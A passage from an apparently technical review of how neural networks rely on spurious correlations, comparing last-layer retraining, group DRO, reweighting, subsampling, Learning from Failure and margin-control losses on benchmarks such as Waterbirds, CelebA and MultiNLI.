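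*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a training method designed for rare groups produces a better representation than standard training. The method is *group DRO*, which uses group labels to minimise the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Standard training | Standard, refitted | Group DRO | Group DRO, refitted |
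|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

(This version of CivilComments has four groups instead of sixteen overlapping ones, so its figures are not comparable with the earlier ones.)

Before the final layer is refitted, group DRO is ahead of standard training by 6 to 47 points. Afterwards, the two methods are within two points of each other. If standard training had stopped these networks from learning the intended feature, group DRO should have kept a clear lead. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO mostly improves the weights in the final layer. When they refitted the final layer at different stages of standard training, the accuracy after refitting was close to its best within five epochs and then stayed about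 the same, even where worst-group accuracy without refitting got worse.

### How few labels the refit needs

LaBonte and colleagues used no group labels and balanced only the classes in the held-out data. Averaged over the same four datasets, this reached 94% of the group-balanced refit's worst-group accuracy, compared with 76% without class balancing. The method has an advantage on Waterbirds, because the validation images already have balanced backgrounds within each class. On CelebA, which lacks this advantage, worst-group accuracy was 73.7% with class balancing and 87.0% with group balancing.

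They came closer with a method that adjusts the existing final layer using only held-out samples selected because the trained network and an earlier checkpoint disagree on them. On every dataset, worst-group accuracy was at most about three points below that of the group-balanced refit. The method used less than 3% of the held-out class labels, sometimes only 20 labels, although they still chose its settings with a small set of group-labelled data. A network can hardly learn a new visual or linguistic feature from 20 samples, so the representation must already have contained it.

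But balancing the classes helps too, which makes the improvement after a refit harder to interpret. Only 15% of the people in CelebA's training set are blond, and a model can miss blond men because it rarely predicts "blond" at all. Some of the improvement may come from correcting that tendency, not from reducing the weight on the shortcut. LaBonte and colleagues call for further study of the idea that networks learn the intended feature but underweight it.

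### Birds on a grey background

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the original networks without changing any weights after training. They fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of aligned samples, then tested them on images of the test birds against a plain grey background.

| Aligned share in training | Worst group, normal test images | Worst group, birds on grey |
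|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The original final layer uses the bird well when no background competes with it. They found that the network's score for a whole picture is close to the sum of its scores for the two parts:

$$f(\text{bird on background}) \approx f(\text{bird}) + f(\text{background})$$

If the bird contributes 2 towards "waterbird" and a land background contributes 3 towards "landbird", the network predicts "landbird" because the background outweighs the intended feature, the bird.

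They then swapped the roles, so that the network had to classify the background and the bird became the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was similar to before, at 77.4% when 95% of the training samples were aligned and 36.1% when all of them were. With the birds removed, it was about 93% in both cases. In Nam and colleagues' role swap, only one feature of each pair did much harm as the shortcut. Here both birds and backgrounds did harm, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that only an easier feature can. Pretraining may have made both features easy to learn, so that the network combined two useful but imperfect signals.

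### Separate subnetworks for the two features

Experiments on small networks show how one network can hold both features. In *Complexity Matters*, the shortcut is the product of four inputs and the intended feature is the product of ten. When 90% of the samples were bias-aligned, the units of a two-layer network divided into one set that had learned the shortcut and kept large weights on its inputs, and another that gradually learned the intended feature. Refitting the final layer worked by reducing the weight on the shortcut units relative to the others.

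Units are harder to label in image networks, so the study fitted the final layer twice, once to predict each feature. Very few units had large weights both times. This is weaker evidence that units are divided between the features, because it covers only the last layer.

The study's loss formula shows how a learned feature can still lose. Suppose the intended units add $c$ to every sample's margin, while the shortcut units add $s$ to the margin of aligned samples and subtract $s$ from that of conflicting ones. At an aligned share $q$, the average log-loss is

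$$L = q\log\left(1+e^{-(c+s)}\right) + (1-q)\log\left(1+e^{-(c-s)}\right)$$

For each strength of the intended feature, some value of $s$ minimises this loss. When $q$ is 0.95, the values are:

| Intended contribution $c$ | Best shortcut contribution $s$ | Margin on conflicting samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | −2.94 |
| 1 | 2.17 | −1.17 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.51 | 2.49 |

At $c = 1$ the network has learned the intended feature, which alone would classify every sample correctly, but it still misclassifies every conflicting sample. On balanced data the best $s$ is zero for any $c$, so refitting on such data corrects all these errors. This also explains why the study found that refitting helped most early in training, when the intended feature was still weak.

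*Complexity Matters* states that the best $s$ shrinks to zero as $c$ grows, but the formula gives a limit of half the starting value of $s$, or 1.47 at this aligned share. The shortcut weight reached the same ceiling in Nagarajan and colleagues' four-point dataset. Either way, the shortcut stays in use throughout training. In the experiments, the network kept the shortcut after learning the intended feature, except when the correlation was weak, with an aligned share of about 60%, and the shortcut faded.

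LaBonte and Muthukumar found the same division in their XOR simulations, where more units were devoted to XOR as the share of conflicting samples grew. When conflicting samples are vanishingly rare, as their theorem assumes, the units contain almost none of the XOR feature, so a refit should recover little of it.

Last-layer retraining assumes that networks learn both the shortcut and the intended feature, but this assumption still lacks a theoretical justification. The theory in *Complexity Matters* does not provide one, because it assumes the division into subnetworks that was seen in the experiments. It does suggest one way the intended feature could stay missing. Once a unit's weights on the shortcut are large enough, the inputs of the intended feature no longer affect whether the unit is active, and the unit receives no gradient for learning them. A small network may then have too few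 units left to learn the intended feature.

### What a linear readout can show

A successful refit shows that a linear classifier can find the intended feature in the representation, but that feature may have come from pretraining rather than from training on the biased data. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the contributions of pretraining and biased training by leaving out one or the other. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

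| Network | Waterbirds, original | Waterbirds, refitted | CelebA, original | CelebA, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then trained on the biased data | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Pretrained only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |
| Trained on the biased data from random weights | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, nearly all of a network's information about birds comes from pretraining. A network trained from random weights does little better than guessing, even after a refit. The background may have kept it from learning bird features, but Kirichenko and colleagues point to the size of the dataset, and 4,795 photographs may be too few to learn about birds from scratch. Comparing this network with one trained from random weights on equally many photographs without the correlation would help separate the two causes.

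Izmailov and colleagues found that a larger network, pretrained on a collection whose classes include many of the same bird species, reached 94.0% after a refit without any training on Waterbirds. Training on Waterbirds raised this to 94.3%. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of feature learning. For the same reason, high refitted accuracy on Waterbirds is weak evidence that a network can learn the intended feature from biased data. CelebA provides better evidence, because the network that started from random weights reached 85.0%, seven points more than one trained only on the balanced portraits.

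On MultiNLI, a model needs both pretraining and training on the biased data to learn the intended feature well. Refitting BERT before any training on the task gives a worst-group accuracy of 37.4%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. Training it on the biased data first raises this to 73.8%, but the same architecture trained from random weights reaches only 45.4%. A linear classifier could still detect negation words in the representation of the network trained from random weights, with a worst-group accuracy of 94.9%, so the shortcut was present while much of the intended feature was missing.

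A failed refit is also ambiguous, because the feature may be present in a nonlinear form or in an earlier layer. In the XOR task, for example, the raw inputs determine the label, but no linear classifier can extract it. A failed refit therefore shows only that the final layer can't easily use the feature.

### Refitting on samples the network has already fitted

The choice of samples for the refit also matters. Kirichenko and colleagues compared held-out data with balanced subsets of the original training data. In addition, they trained networks without the minority groups and then used the omitted samples in the refit. The table again gives worst-group accuracy.

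| Samples used for the refit | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Training samples the network had seen | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| Training samples, with the minority groups unseen | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |

On CelebA, a network that had never seen a blond man gave a better result than one that had trained on all 1,387 of them. Memorisation would explain this. If a network has fitted those portraits through their noise, its representation separates them by that noise, so a new final layer can classify them without using hair colour. The new layer cannot do this with portraits that the network has not seen.

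LaBonte and colleagues found something similar when they split the training data in two, trained on one part and refitted on the other with only the classes balanced. Worst-group accuracy was up to 17% higher than with class-balanced training on all the data, although both parts had the same shortage of conflicting samples. They describe the result as unexplained, but memorisation would produce it too. A network can therefore both underweight the intended feature and memorise exceptions, as the linear models in the memorisation argument do.

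### Newer methods that correct a frozen representation

Recent methods for repairing biased networks assume that the representation contains both the intended feature and the shortcut. The method in *Let Samples Speak* rescales each number in the frozen representation separately to shrink those that carry the shortcut, then trains a new final layer. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* extends this method by using several other pretrained networks to help guess which samples are bias-conflicting. Neither method uses group labels.

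The 2026 method raises worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 93.1% on Waterbirds, from 47.2% to 89.1% on CelebA, and from 31.2% to 71.4% on a set of chest X-rays. It uses the other networks only to select samples, so every feature in the final classifier comes from the biased network. This supports the view that the biased network had adequately learned the intended feature but weighted it wrongly. The gains are smaller on two speech emotion recognition datasets, at 7.4 and 4.5 points. The intended feature may be harder to recover there, or the method may be worse at finding the conflicting samples.

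All the networks were pretrained, so these results don't show that biased training teaches the intended feature. The method also works only if it can recover the intended features from the frozen representation, which the paper lists as a limitation.

### Networks without pretraining

The clearest cases of a missing feature come from networks that start with random weights. Following Shah and colleagues, Kirichenko and colleagues stacked two images, using a handwritten 0 or 1 on top as the shortcut. The label depended on the bottom image, which showed a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When 95% or 99% of the training images were aligned, a refitted ResNet-20 classified the bottom images almost as well as a network trained without the digits on top.

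When every training image was aligned, the original networks scored 0% on their worst group in all three tasks. Kirichenko and colleagues also refitted a network trained only on the top digits, to find out whether the original networks had learned anything about the bottom half.

| Bottom half | Refit of a network trained only on the top digits | Refit of a network trained on fully aligned joined images |
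|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 92.5% | 99% |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% | About the same |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | About the same |

The network learned to tell 7s from 9s even though the digit on top already gave the answer. It shows no sign of having learned anything about the clothes or vehicles. The 92% for clothes reflects only how well features for one kind of picture transfer to another, though without the comparison it would look like proof that the network had learned a feature for clothes.

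This agrees with Shah and colleagues' finding that networks ignore photographs when a digit always gives the answer. A few exceptions were enough to change this for cars and trucks, but they may not be enough for every feature. Shah and colleagues' networks ignored the slab features even when the simple feature left some samples unexplained. (Their shuffling test examined the output, so the slabs could in principle have been present in the hidden layers.)

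In a version of Colored MNIST with five classes and five colours, whether the intended feature is missing or present but outweighed depends on the share of aligned samples. Without the correlation, a small convolutional network has a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%.

| Aligned share | Worst group, original | Worst group, refitted |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
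| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

When 95% of the training samples are aligned, the original network scores 54 points below the unbiased one, and a refit recovers all but three of those points. Almost all of the loss therefore comes from how the network weights its features. At 99.5%, a refit leaves a gap of 14 points, so the representation has also become worse. It may have lost more than 14 points, since some of the accuracy after the refit could come from general-purpose features, as it did for the clothes.

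Digits are easy to learn. If the intended feature is harder, networks should start failing to learn it at a lower share of aligned samples. Pretraining has the opposite effect because it can teach the network the feature before it sees any biased data. "Present but outweighed" is therefore the better description for a network pretrained on a familiar subject, even when the training set has no conflicting samples. That description fits a network trained from random weights only if the training set has enough conflicting samples to teach a feature of that difficulty.

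## What changes to training reveal about the cause

Last-layer retraining can show what a network has learned, but not why standard training gave the shortcut so much weight. Changing the training itself tests the cause more directly, because the competing explanations imply that different changes should help.

### Adding weight or discarding data

Two simple methods balance the groups in a training set. Reweighting keeps every sample but gives all groups the same total weight. Subsampling discards samples at random until every group is the size of the smallest. In Waterbirds, reweighting gives each waterbird on land about 62 times the weight of each landbird on land, while subsampling keeps 56 images per group, or 224 in all.

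Both methods remove the correlation between the shortcut and the label from the average loss, so both should work if the shortcut does harm only because it is informative, or only because aligned samples dominate the gradient. Reweighting should even work slightly better because it uses all the data, which is why *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) favors it for small models.

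On the memorisation view, reweighting and subsampling should have different effects on models that can fit every sample. Training moves such a model towards the max-margin classifier. Reweighting doesn't change that classifier, but subsampling does, because the classifier no longer has to fit the discarded samples.

The earlier example with 950 aligned and 50 conflicting samples shows why this should help. Relying on the shortcut required squared weights totalling $190/\sigma^2$, compared with $462/\sigma^2$ for the intended feature. Reweighting changes neither figure, since a sample needs the same margin whatever its weight in the loss. Subsampling leaves 50 samples of each kind and reduces the total for the intended feature to about $46/\sigma^2$. The shortcut now lowers as many margins as it raises, so using it doesn't reduce the total, and a model that doesn't use the intended feature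 has to memorise all 100 samples, which requires $100/\sigma^2$.

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues compared two ways of balancing groups, subsampling and reweighting, on CelebA. A large model trained on a subsample containing only 3.4% of the training data had a worst-group error of 15.1%. The best reweighted model, which was also the smallest, used all the data and had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. The two models also differed in size, but large reweighted models had worst-group errors above 60%. Increasing model size reduced both average and worst-group error under subsampling but raised worst-group error under reweighting.

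Reweighting did not repair the large models, which is good evidence for the memorisation view. If the only cause were that aligned samples dominate the gradient, reweighting should have repaired these models too.

However, *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that earlier work had shown that weights have no effect only in the case of losses with exponential tails, such as log-loss. With such a loss, extra weight acts like subtracting a constant from the margin, which stops mattering as margins grow. If the loss instead shrinks like $1/m$ for a margin $m$, the gradient shrinks like $1/m^2$. Giving a sample 19 times the weight is then like dividing its margin by $\sqrt{19}$, about 4.4, and this ratio stays the same with longer training.

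Training also rarely runs long enough to reach the limit. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) tracked worst-group accuracy during training and found that reweighted networks sometimes got worse in long runs, while subsampled ones were steadier. This would be expected if sample weights matter early in training and lose their influence later. But subsampling leaves a smaller dataset, which a model can overfit more easily, as Puli and colleagues note.

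### Minimising the worst group's loss

Written out, the objective of group DRO is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training samples in group $g$. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high, so the weights depend on how well the network does on each group as well as on the group's size.

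A network that fits every training sample has almost no loss in any group, so it is already close to optimal for both group DRO and standard training. The memorisation view therefore predicts that group DRO will need to be combined with something that stops the network from fitting every sample. Sagawa and colleagues tried multiplying the usual penalty on large weights by 1,000 to 10,000 and, separately, stopping training early. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

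| Settings | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, standard | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

The CelebA results closely match the prediction. Group DRO alone does not improve worst-group accuracy and the penalty alone lowers it, but together they more than double it. The penalty makes it harder to memorise the rare group, and group DRO prevents training from lowering the average loss by doing worse on that group.

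Waterbirds is an exception. Group DRO raises accuracy by 17 points at the usual settings, even though the networks trained with and without it both classify every training image correctly. An argument about the end point of training can't explain this gain, so the path a network takes to zero training error must matter too.

Some overfitting remains even with the strong penalty. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues then added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant and $n_g$ is the group's size, so that training would fit small groups more closely. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. Some of the failure therefore comes from having only a few dozen images to learn from, regardless of which feature the other images favour.

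### Using a network's early mistakes

If a network learns the shortcut first, the samples it gets wrong early in training should mostly be the bias-conflicting ones. *Learning from Failure* uses this idea to train without group labels. Nam and colleagues train two networks side by side. The first is meant to learn only the shortcut, and its mistakes determine how much each sample counts in training the second.

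Ordinary log-loss doesn't suit the first network, because confidently misclassified samples push hardest and eventually teach it something about the intended feature. Nam and colleagues instead use *generalised cross-entropy*,

$$\ell_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1 - p^{\kappa}}{\kappa}$$

where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label and $\kappa$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Its gradient is the log-loss gradient multiplied by $p^\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.7$, a sample whose correct label has a probability of 90% keeps 93% of its usual push, while one at 1% keeps only 4%. Once the network has learned the colour rule, the conflicting digits hardly affect it.

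The second network trains on log-loss, with each sample weighted by

$$W(x) = \frac{\ell_1(x)}{\ell_1(x) + \ell_2(x)}$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the log-losses of the two networks on that sample. Suppose the second network has a loss of 0.5 on both a red 1 and a red 7, when red goes with 1. The first network might have a loss of 0.01 on the red 1 and 4.6 on the red 7, which gives weights of 0.02 and 0.90.

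The table gives accuracy on conflicting digits in Colored MNIST. Group DRO had access to the group labels.

| Aligned share | Standard training | Learning from Failure | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75.2% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| 98% | 58.1% | 80.7% | 74.3% |
| 99% | 44.8% | 74.2% | 69.6% |
| 99.5% | 28.2% | 63.5% | 57.1% |

The gain grows as conflicting samples become rarer, reaching 35 points when 99.5% of samples are aligned. On CelebA, accuracy on people whose hair colour conflicts with the shortcut rose from 52.5% to 81.2%, close to group DRO's 83.4%. The second network was right on about 80% of both aligned and conflicting digits, so it did worse on aligned digits than standard training, which gets nearly all of them right.

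A further experiment tests the timing claim. When Nam and colleagues trained the first network with ordinary log-loss, the gain on Colored MNIST disappeared. With 99% of samples aligned, accuracy on conflicting digits was 44.4%, about the same as with standard training. An ordinary network learns the colour rule first but then starts to learn the digits, so its mistakes identify the conflicting samples less clearly. The method depends on keeping the first network at the stage where it has learned little besides the shortcut.

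These results support the claim about the order of learning. They are weaker evidence about why that order does lasting harm, since every explanation except memorisation predicts that extra weight on conflicting samples will help. The memorisation explanation needs a reason why reweighting works here at all. One possible reason is that aligned samples start with weights close to zero, so they are nearly discarded while the second network is learning its features.

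### When the first network memorises too

Generalised cross-entropy doesn't always keep the first network from fitting the conflicting samples. In *Echoes*, Hu, Tu and Sang (2023) trained networks with this loss and with ordinary log-loss for 30 epochs on two image tasks, each with two shortcuts. With both losses, the error on every group of conflicting training samples fell during training, and on CelebA the log-loss network's error ended close to zero.

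The weighting formula fails when the first network memorises its training images. If that network's loss on the red 7 falls from 4.6 to 0.01, the image's weight drops from 0.90 to 0.02, the same as an aligned digit's, so the second network's training no longer emphasises it.

Stopping the first network after an epoch or two does not fully solve the problem, because the network may not have learned the shortcut well enough by then. If 95% of samples are aligned and the network misclassifies only 5% of those, the method will wrongly pick out almost as many samples as there are conflicting ones in the whole dataset. Hu and colleagues also point out that choosing when to stop requires a validation set with known groups, which the method is supposed to do without.

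One remedy trains two networks and shrinks a sample's weight after each epoch in which the first network misclassifies it. The first network therefore trains less and less on the conflicting samples and has less chance to memorise them. The second network uses the inverse of these weights. This works because the shortcut is easy to learn from part of the data. With only 20% of the UrbanCars training images, accuracy on aligned test images was still 85.2%, down from 92.4%.

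Memorisation can also help find the conflicting samples. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, fully trained a network on Waterbirds, then blurred each training image and recorded whether the prediction changed. It changed for about 70% of the images in each conflicting group, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Balancing the training using groups guessed from these changes raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with the true groups.

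Kumar concludes that the network memorised the conflicting images individually, which made those predictions fragile. But the blur removes fine detail from the bird and keeps the coarse colours of the background. A network that recognised the bird but gave too much weight to the background would also change its prediction on many conflicting images when they were blurred. The test therefore identifies these images well but does not show that the network memorised them. It also covers only one dataset and one training run.

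### Choosing samples by two kinds of difficulty

Researchers often rank training samples by how hard they are for a network to learn, for instance by averaging each sample's loss over training. This average takes little compute to calculate and can also approximate a *memorisation score*, which measures how much a prediction depends on having that sample in the training set. In biased data, this ranking mostly separates aligned from conflicting samples. For example, a common-looking gull on land can rank as harder than an unusual gull on water.

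*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* uses two networks to measure separately how hard a sample's shortcut and its intended feature are to learn. The first network learns the shortcut from a dataset that gives low-loss samples more weight after every epoch. The second network then trains with the first network's log-probabilities added to its own output. Because the first network already predicts most aligned samples well, the second reduces its loss most by learning the intended feature. A sample's average loss in the first network measures the difficulty of its shortcut, and its average loss in the second measures the difficulty of its intended feature.

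The method uses the first score to find samples that are probably bias-conflicting and selects as many of them as it can. It fills the remaining places with aligned samples chosen by the second score, then trains an ordinary network on the selection. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with classes balanced in every case. MetaShift is a photograph collection, and UrbanCars-B is a version of UrbanCars.

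| Dataset | All the data | Random 10% | Selected 10% | Random 10% with balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 62.2% | 91.9% | 92.7% |
| Colored MNIST, 99.5% aligned | 56.6% | 1.8% | 83.4% | 71.7% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 66.0% | 79.4% | 70.1% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 51.1% | 84.3% | 84.0% |

As in the subsampling experiment, discarding most of the data helps if the right samples remain. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B, balancing the groups can explain the whole gain. On Colored MNIST and MetaShift, the selected samples do about 10 points better than a random balanced subset, which suggests that the choice of aligned samples matters. But the balanced result on Colored MNIST varied by about 14 points between runs, so the comparison on that dataset is uncertain.

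The choice of aligned samples could matter because, in Nagarajan and colleagues' account of geometric skew, the shortcut most reduces the weight needed for aligned samples whose intended feature is weak. When the selection is large enough, the 2026 method prioritizes aligned samples with an easy intended feature, which should make this reduction smaller. For small selections, it takes samples with a range of difficulties to keep the data diverse.

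### Making the margins equal

Puli and colleagues attribute the failure to a preference for the max-margin classifier, which allows some margins to be much larger than others. A model that relies on the shortcut tends to have larger margins on aligned samples than on conflicting ones. If they are right, training that makes all margins equal should remove the failure.

They prove this for their linear data, in which the intended feature is the label itself. If there are more training samples than input dimensions, and a linear classifier gives every training sample the same positive margin $b$, then with probability 1 its weight is $b$ on the intended feature and zero on everything else.

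The reason is simple. If the intended feature contributes $c$ to each margin and the shortcut contributes $s$ on aligned samples, the margins are $c+s$ on aligned samples and $c-s$ on conflicting ones. These are equal only if $s$ is zero, unless the noise inputs make up the difference exactly for every sample. With fewer inputs than samples, they can't. (The argument needs at least one conflicting sample, which a large random draw will almost always contain. Without one, the shortcut is just a scaled copy of the label.)

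To encourage equal margins, Puli and colleagues use losses that fall until the margin reaches a certain size and then rise again. The simplest of the four adds a penalty to the log-loss:

$$\ell = \log(1+e^{-m}) + \lambda m^2$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, this loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.2. A confidently correct sample now pushes the weights back down, whereas under plain log-loss it would keep pushing its margin up. Another of the losses multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, $1-\sigma(m/T)$, before computing the log-loss. Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $T$ a constant. It is lowest when the margin is about $1.28T$. (The paper gives $0.278T$, which is the margin after shrinking.)

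This second loss gave almost perfect test accuracy in the linear simulation where standard training scored below 40%. The table shows worst-group accuracy on real data, with the range for all four losses. Just Train Twice, a rival method, gives extra weight to the samples that a first network misclassifies.

| Dataset | Group labels for choosing settings | Standard training | Margin control | Just Train Twice |
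|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Yes | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 75.2% |
| Waterbirds | Yes | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 71.7% |
| CivilComments | Yes | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 69.9% |
| CelebA | No | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% | 53.3% |
| Waterbirds | No | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% | 71.7% |
| CivilComments | No | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% | 53.4% |

Margin control beats standard training in every row without using group labels in training, but a large part of the failure remains. On Waterbirds, its best result is 80.5%, while refitting the last layer on balanced images gives about 93%. Puli and colleagues also gave each class its own settings because the classes are unequal in size, so some of the gain may come from correcting a tendency to predict the common class. Each figure is an average of only two runs.

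In Puli and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, adjusting the learning rate and the weight penalty changed the worst-group accuracy of standard training, their baseline, by more than 20 points. The best network came from epoch 13 of a run with large values of both, and its loss was about 0.4 on both aligned and conflicting samples. They argue that these settings happen to control margins. Stopping at epoch 13 would also limit memorisation, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

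### Margins or starved gradients

Pezeshki and colleagues originally designed the squared penalty on margins to counter gradient starvation, so its success could support either explanation. Puli and colleagues point out that the penalty still works on their linear data, even though those data violate an assumption in the starvation proof.

A short calculation also favours the margin account. Suppose a linear model has learned only the shortcut, so that margins are $s$ on aligned samples and $-s$ on conflicting ones. With the penalty, their pushes are

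$$\frac{1}{1+e^{s}} - 2\lambda s \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}} + 2\lambda s$$

These add up to 1 for any $\lambda$. When the shortcut stops growing, the total gradient on the intended feature is therefore $2q(1-q)$, or 0.095 at an aligned share of 95%, with or without the penalty. The penalty doesn't restore the missing gradient, but it lowers the shortcut's ceiling from 2.94 to about 1.05 when $\lambda$ is 0.1, so the intended feature doesn't have to grow as much to outweigh the shortcut. Once the model has learned the intended feature, equal margins are optimal and the shortcut's weight goes to zero.

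### Controlled margins can still leave a shortcut

Lim and colleagues reply that a preference for large margins can't be the only cause. They consider what happens when the penalty on margins becomes very strong. They write it as $\frac{\lambda}{2}m^2$, and as $\lambda$ grows, all margins become small. Near zero, log-loss is almost a straight line with a slope of $-\frac12$, so

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}m^2 \;\approx\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(m - \frac{1}{2\lambda}\right)^2 + \text{constant}$$

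This is a squared error with a target of $1/(2\lambda)$ for every margin. They prove that a linear network's decision boundary approaches the one it would learn from squared error. They had already shown that squared error can favour the shortcut when samples vary within their clusters, so a strong penalty on margins can leave the model relying on the shortcut. A small nonlinear network behaved the same way in a test with four clusters of points.

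How much harm this does depends on the variance within the clusters. For the four overlapping clusters used earlier, with 95% of samples aligned, squared error gives these accuracies on conflicting samples:

| Variance within clusters | Squared-error solution | Intended feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 58% | 84% |

With little variance, the shortcut has some weight but causes few errors. With a lot, it causes many.

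The two theorems don't contradict each other. Puli and colleagues assume an intended feature without noise, so a classifier can make all the margins equal. In Lim and colleagues' data, the intended feature varies within each cluster, and no linear classifier can make the margins equal, however strong the penalty is. The shortcut then helps predict the label, so the reliance on it that remains after margin control fits the view that the shortcut is useful information. Lim and colleagues take their result as a reason to consider the variance of the samples when designing repairs, though their proof covers only linear networks.

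### Recent comparisons

*SAGE* (2026) reports higher worst-group accuracy for methods that use group labels to train all or part of the model than for methods that have to guess the groups, as the table shows.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | To refit the final layer | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Group DRO | Throughout training | 89.9% | 88.9% |
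| Just Train Twice | To choose settings | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Learning from Failure | To choose settings | 78.0% | 77.2% |

The figures for last-layer retraining are the same as those Kirichenko and colleagues reported in 2022, so the four methods were probably not all retested under identical conditions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* likewise marks most of the competing methods' scores on Waterbirds and Colored MNIST as copied from other papers.

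Without group labels even for choosing its settings, Just Train Twice falls to 40.6% on CelebA, about what standard training reaches. The first network's mistakes identify the conflicting samples well only during part of its training, and it is hard to tell which part without labels.

Learning from Failure also helps when the training set has no conflicting samples, so finding them can't be its only effect. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that the method raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 64.9% to 79.1% when 95% of training images are aligned, and from 46.4% to 61.5% when all of them are. The method may give more weight to photographs in which the background is hard to make out, so that the second network has to rely on the bird. If so, it should help much less on fully aligned Colored MNIST, where the colour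 is obvious in every image.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared methods for reducing unequal performance between groups on seven datasets, with five runs each. Well-tuned standard training could match or beat the specialised methods, and no method was best in every case. Some of the gains attributed to removing a cause of failure may therefore come from comparison with a poorly tuned baseline.

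### Repairs that leave the cause in place

A repair can also succeed without changing what the network learned. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) studied chest X-rays in which a chest drain is a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, because doctors treat the condition with a drain. On test images with the correlation reversed, a network trained the standard way ranked a random diseased image above a random healthy one 23% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had clearly learned to rely on the drain.

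According to the paper, standard training matches each group's predictions to how common the disease is in that group, and the disease is much more common among patients with drains. Adjusting the network's output after training to offset this difference raised the study's summary score from 0.37 to 0.73. Last-layer retraining reached 0.56, or 0.62 with the same adjustment. The output adjustment alone changed none of the network's weights, so the network still detected the drain and gave it the same influence on the unadjusted output. The improvement shows that the network had also learned something about the disease, but not whether margins, memorisation or starved gradients led it to rely on the drain.

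High worst-group accuracy also does not guarantee that a network has learned the intended feature in general. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the kinds of image within the minority group at test time, for example by using a different mix of bird species. Most existing repairs lost a noticeable amount of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. On CelebA, the method PDE had the best worst-group accuracy on the original test set but lost about 34.7% when the minority group changed.

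## Whether the failure carries over to natural data and large pretrained models

Many of the experiments described so far used datasets that researchers built around one known shortcut, with 95% to 99.5% of the samples aligned. Kuang and colleagues argue that such datasets misrepresent natural ones. If they are right, the size of the failure and the success of the repairs could be specific to the benchmarks. Large pretrained models add another difficulty, because nobody can count how often a shortcut accompanied a concept in their training data.

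### How biased natural datasets are

Kuang and colleagues describe the bias in a dataset with two numbers. The *magnitude* of a shortcut value $a$ is the divergence that they use in place of entropy:

$$\rho_a = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid a)}$$

It is zero when the value gives no information about the label. The *prevalence* is the share of samples whose shortcut value exceeds a chosen threshold in magnitude. The earlier figures of 8% for COCO and 15% for COMPAS are prevalences at a threshold of 0.1.

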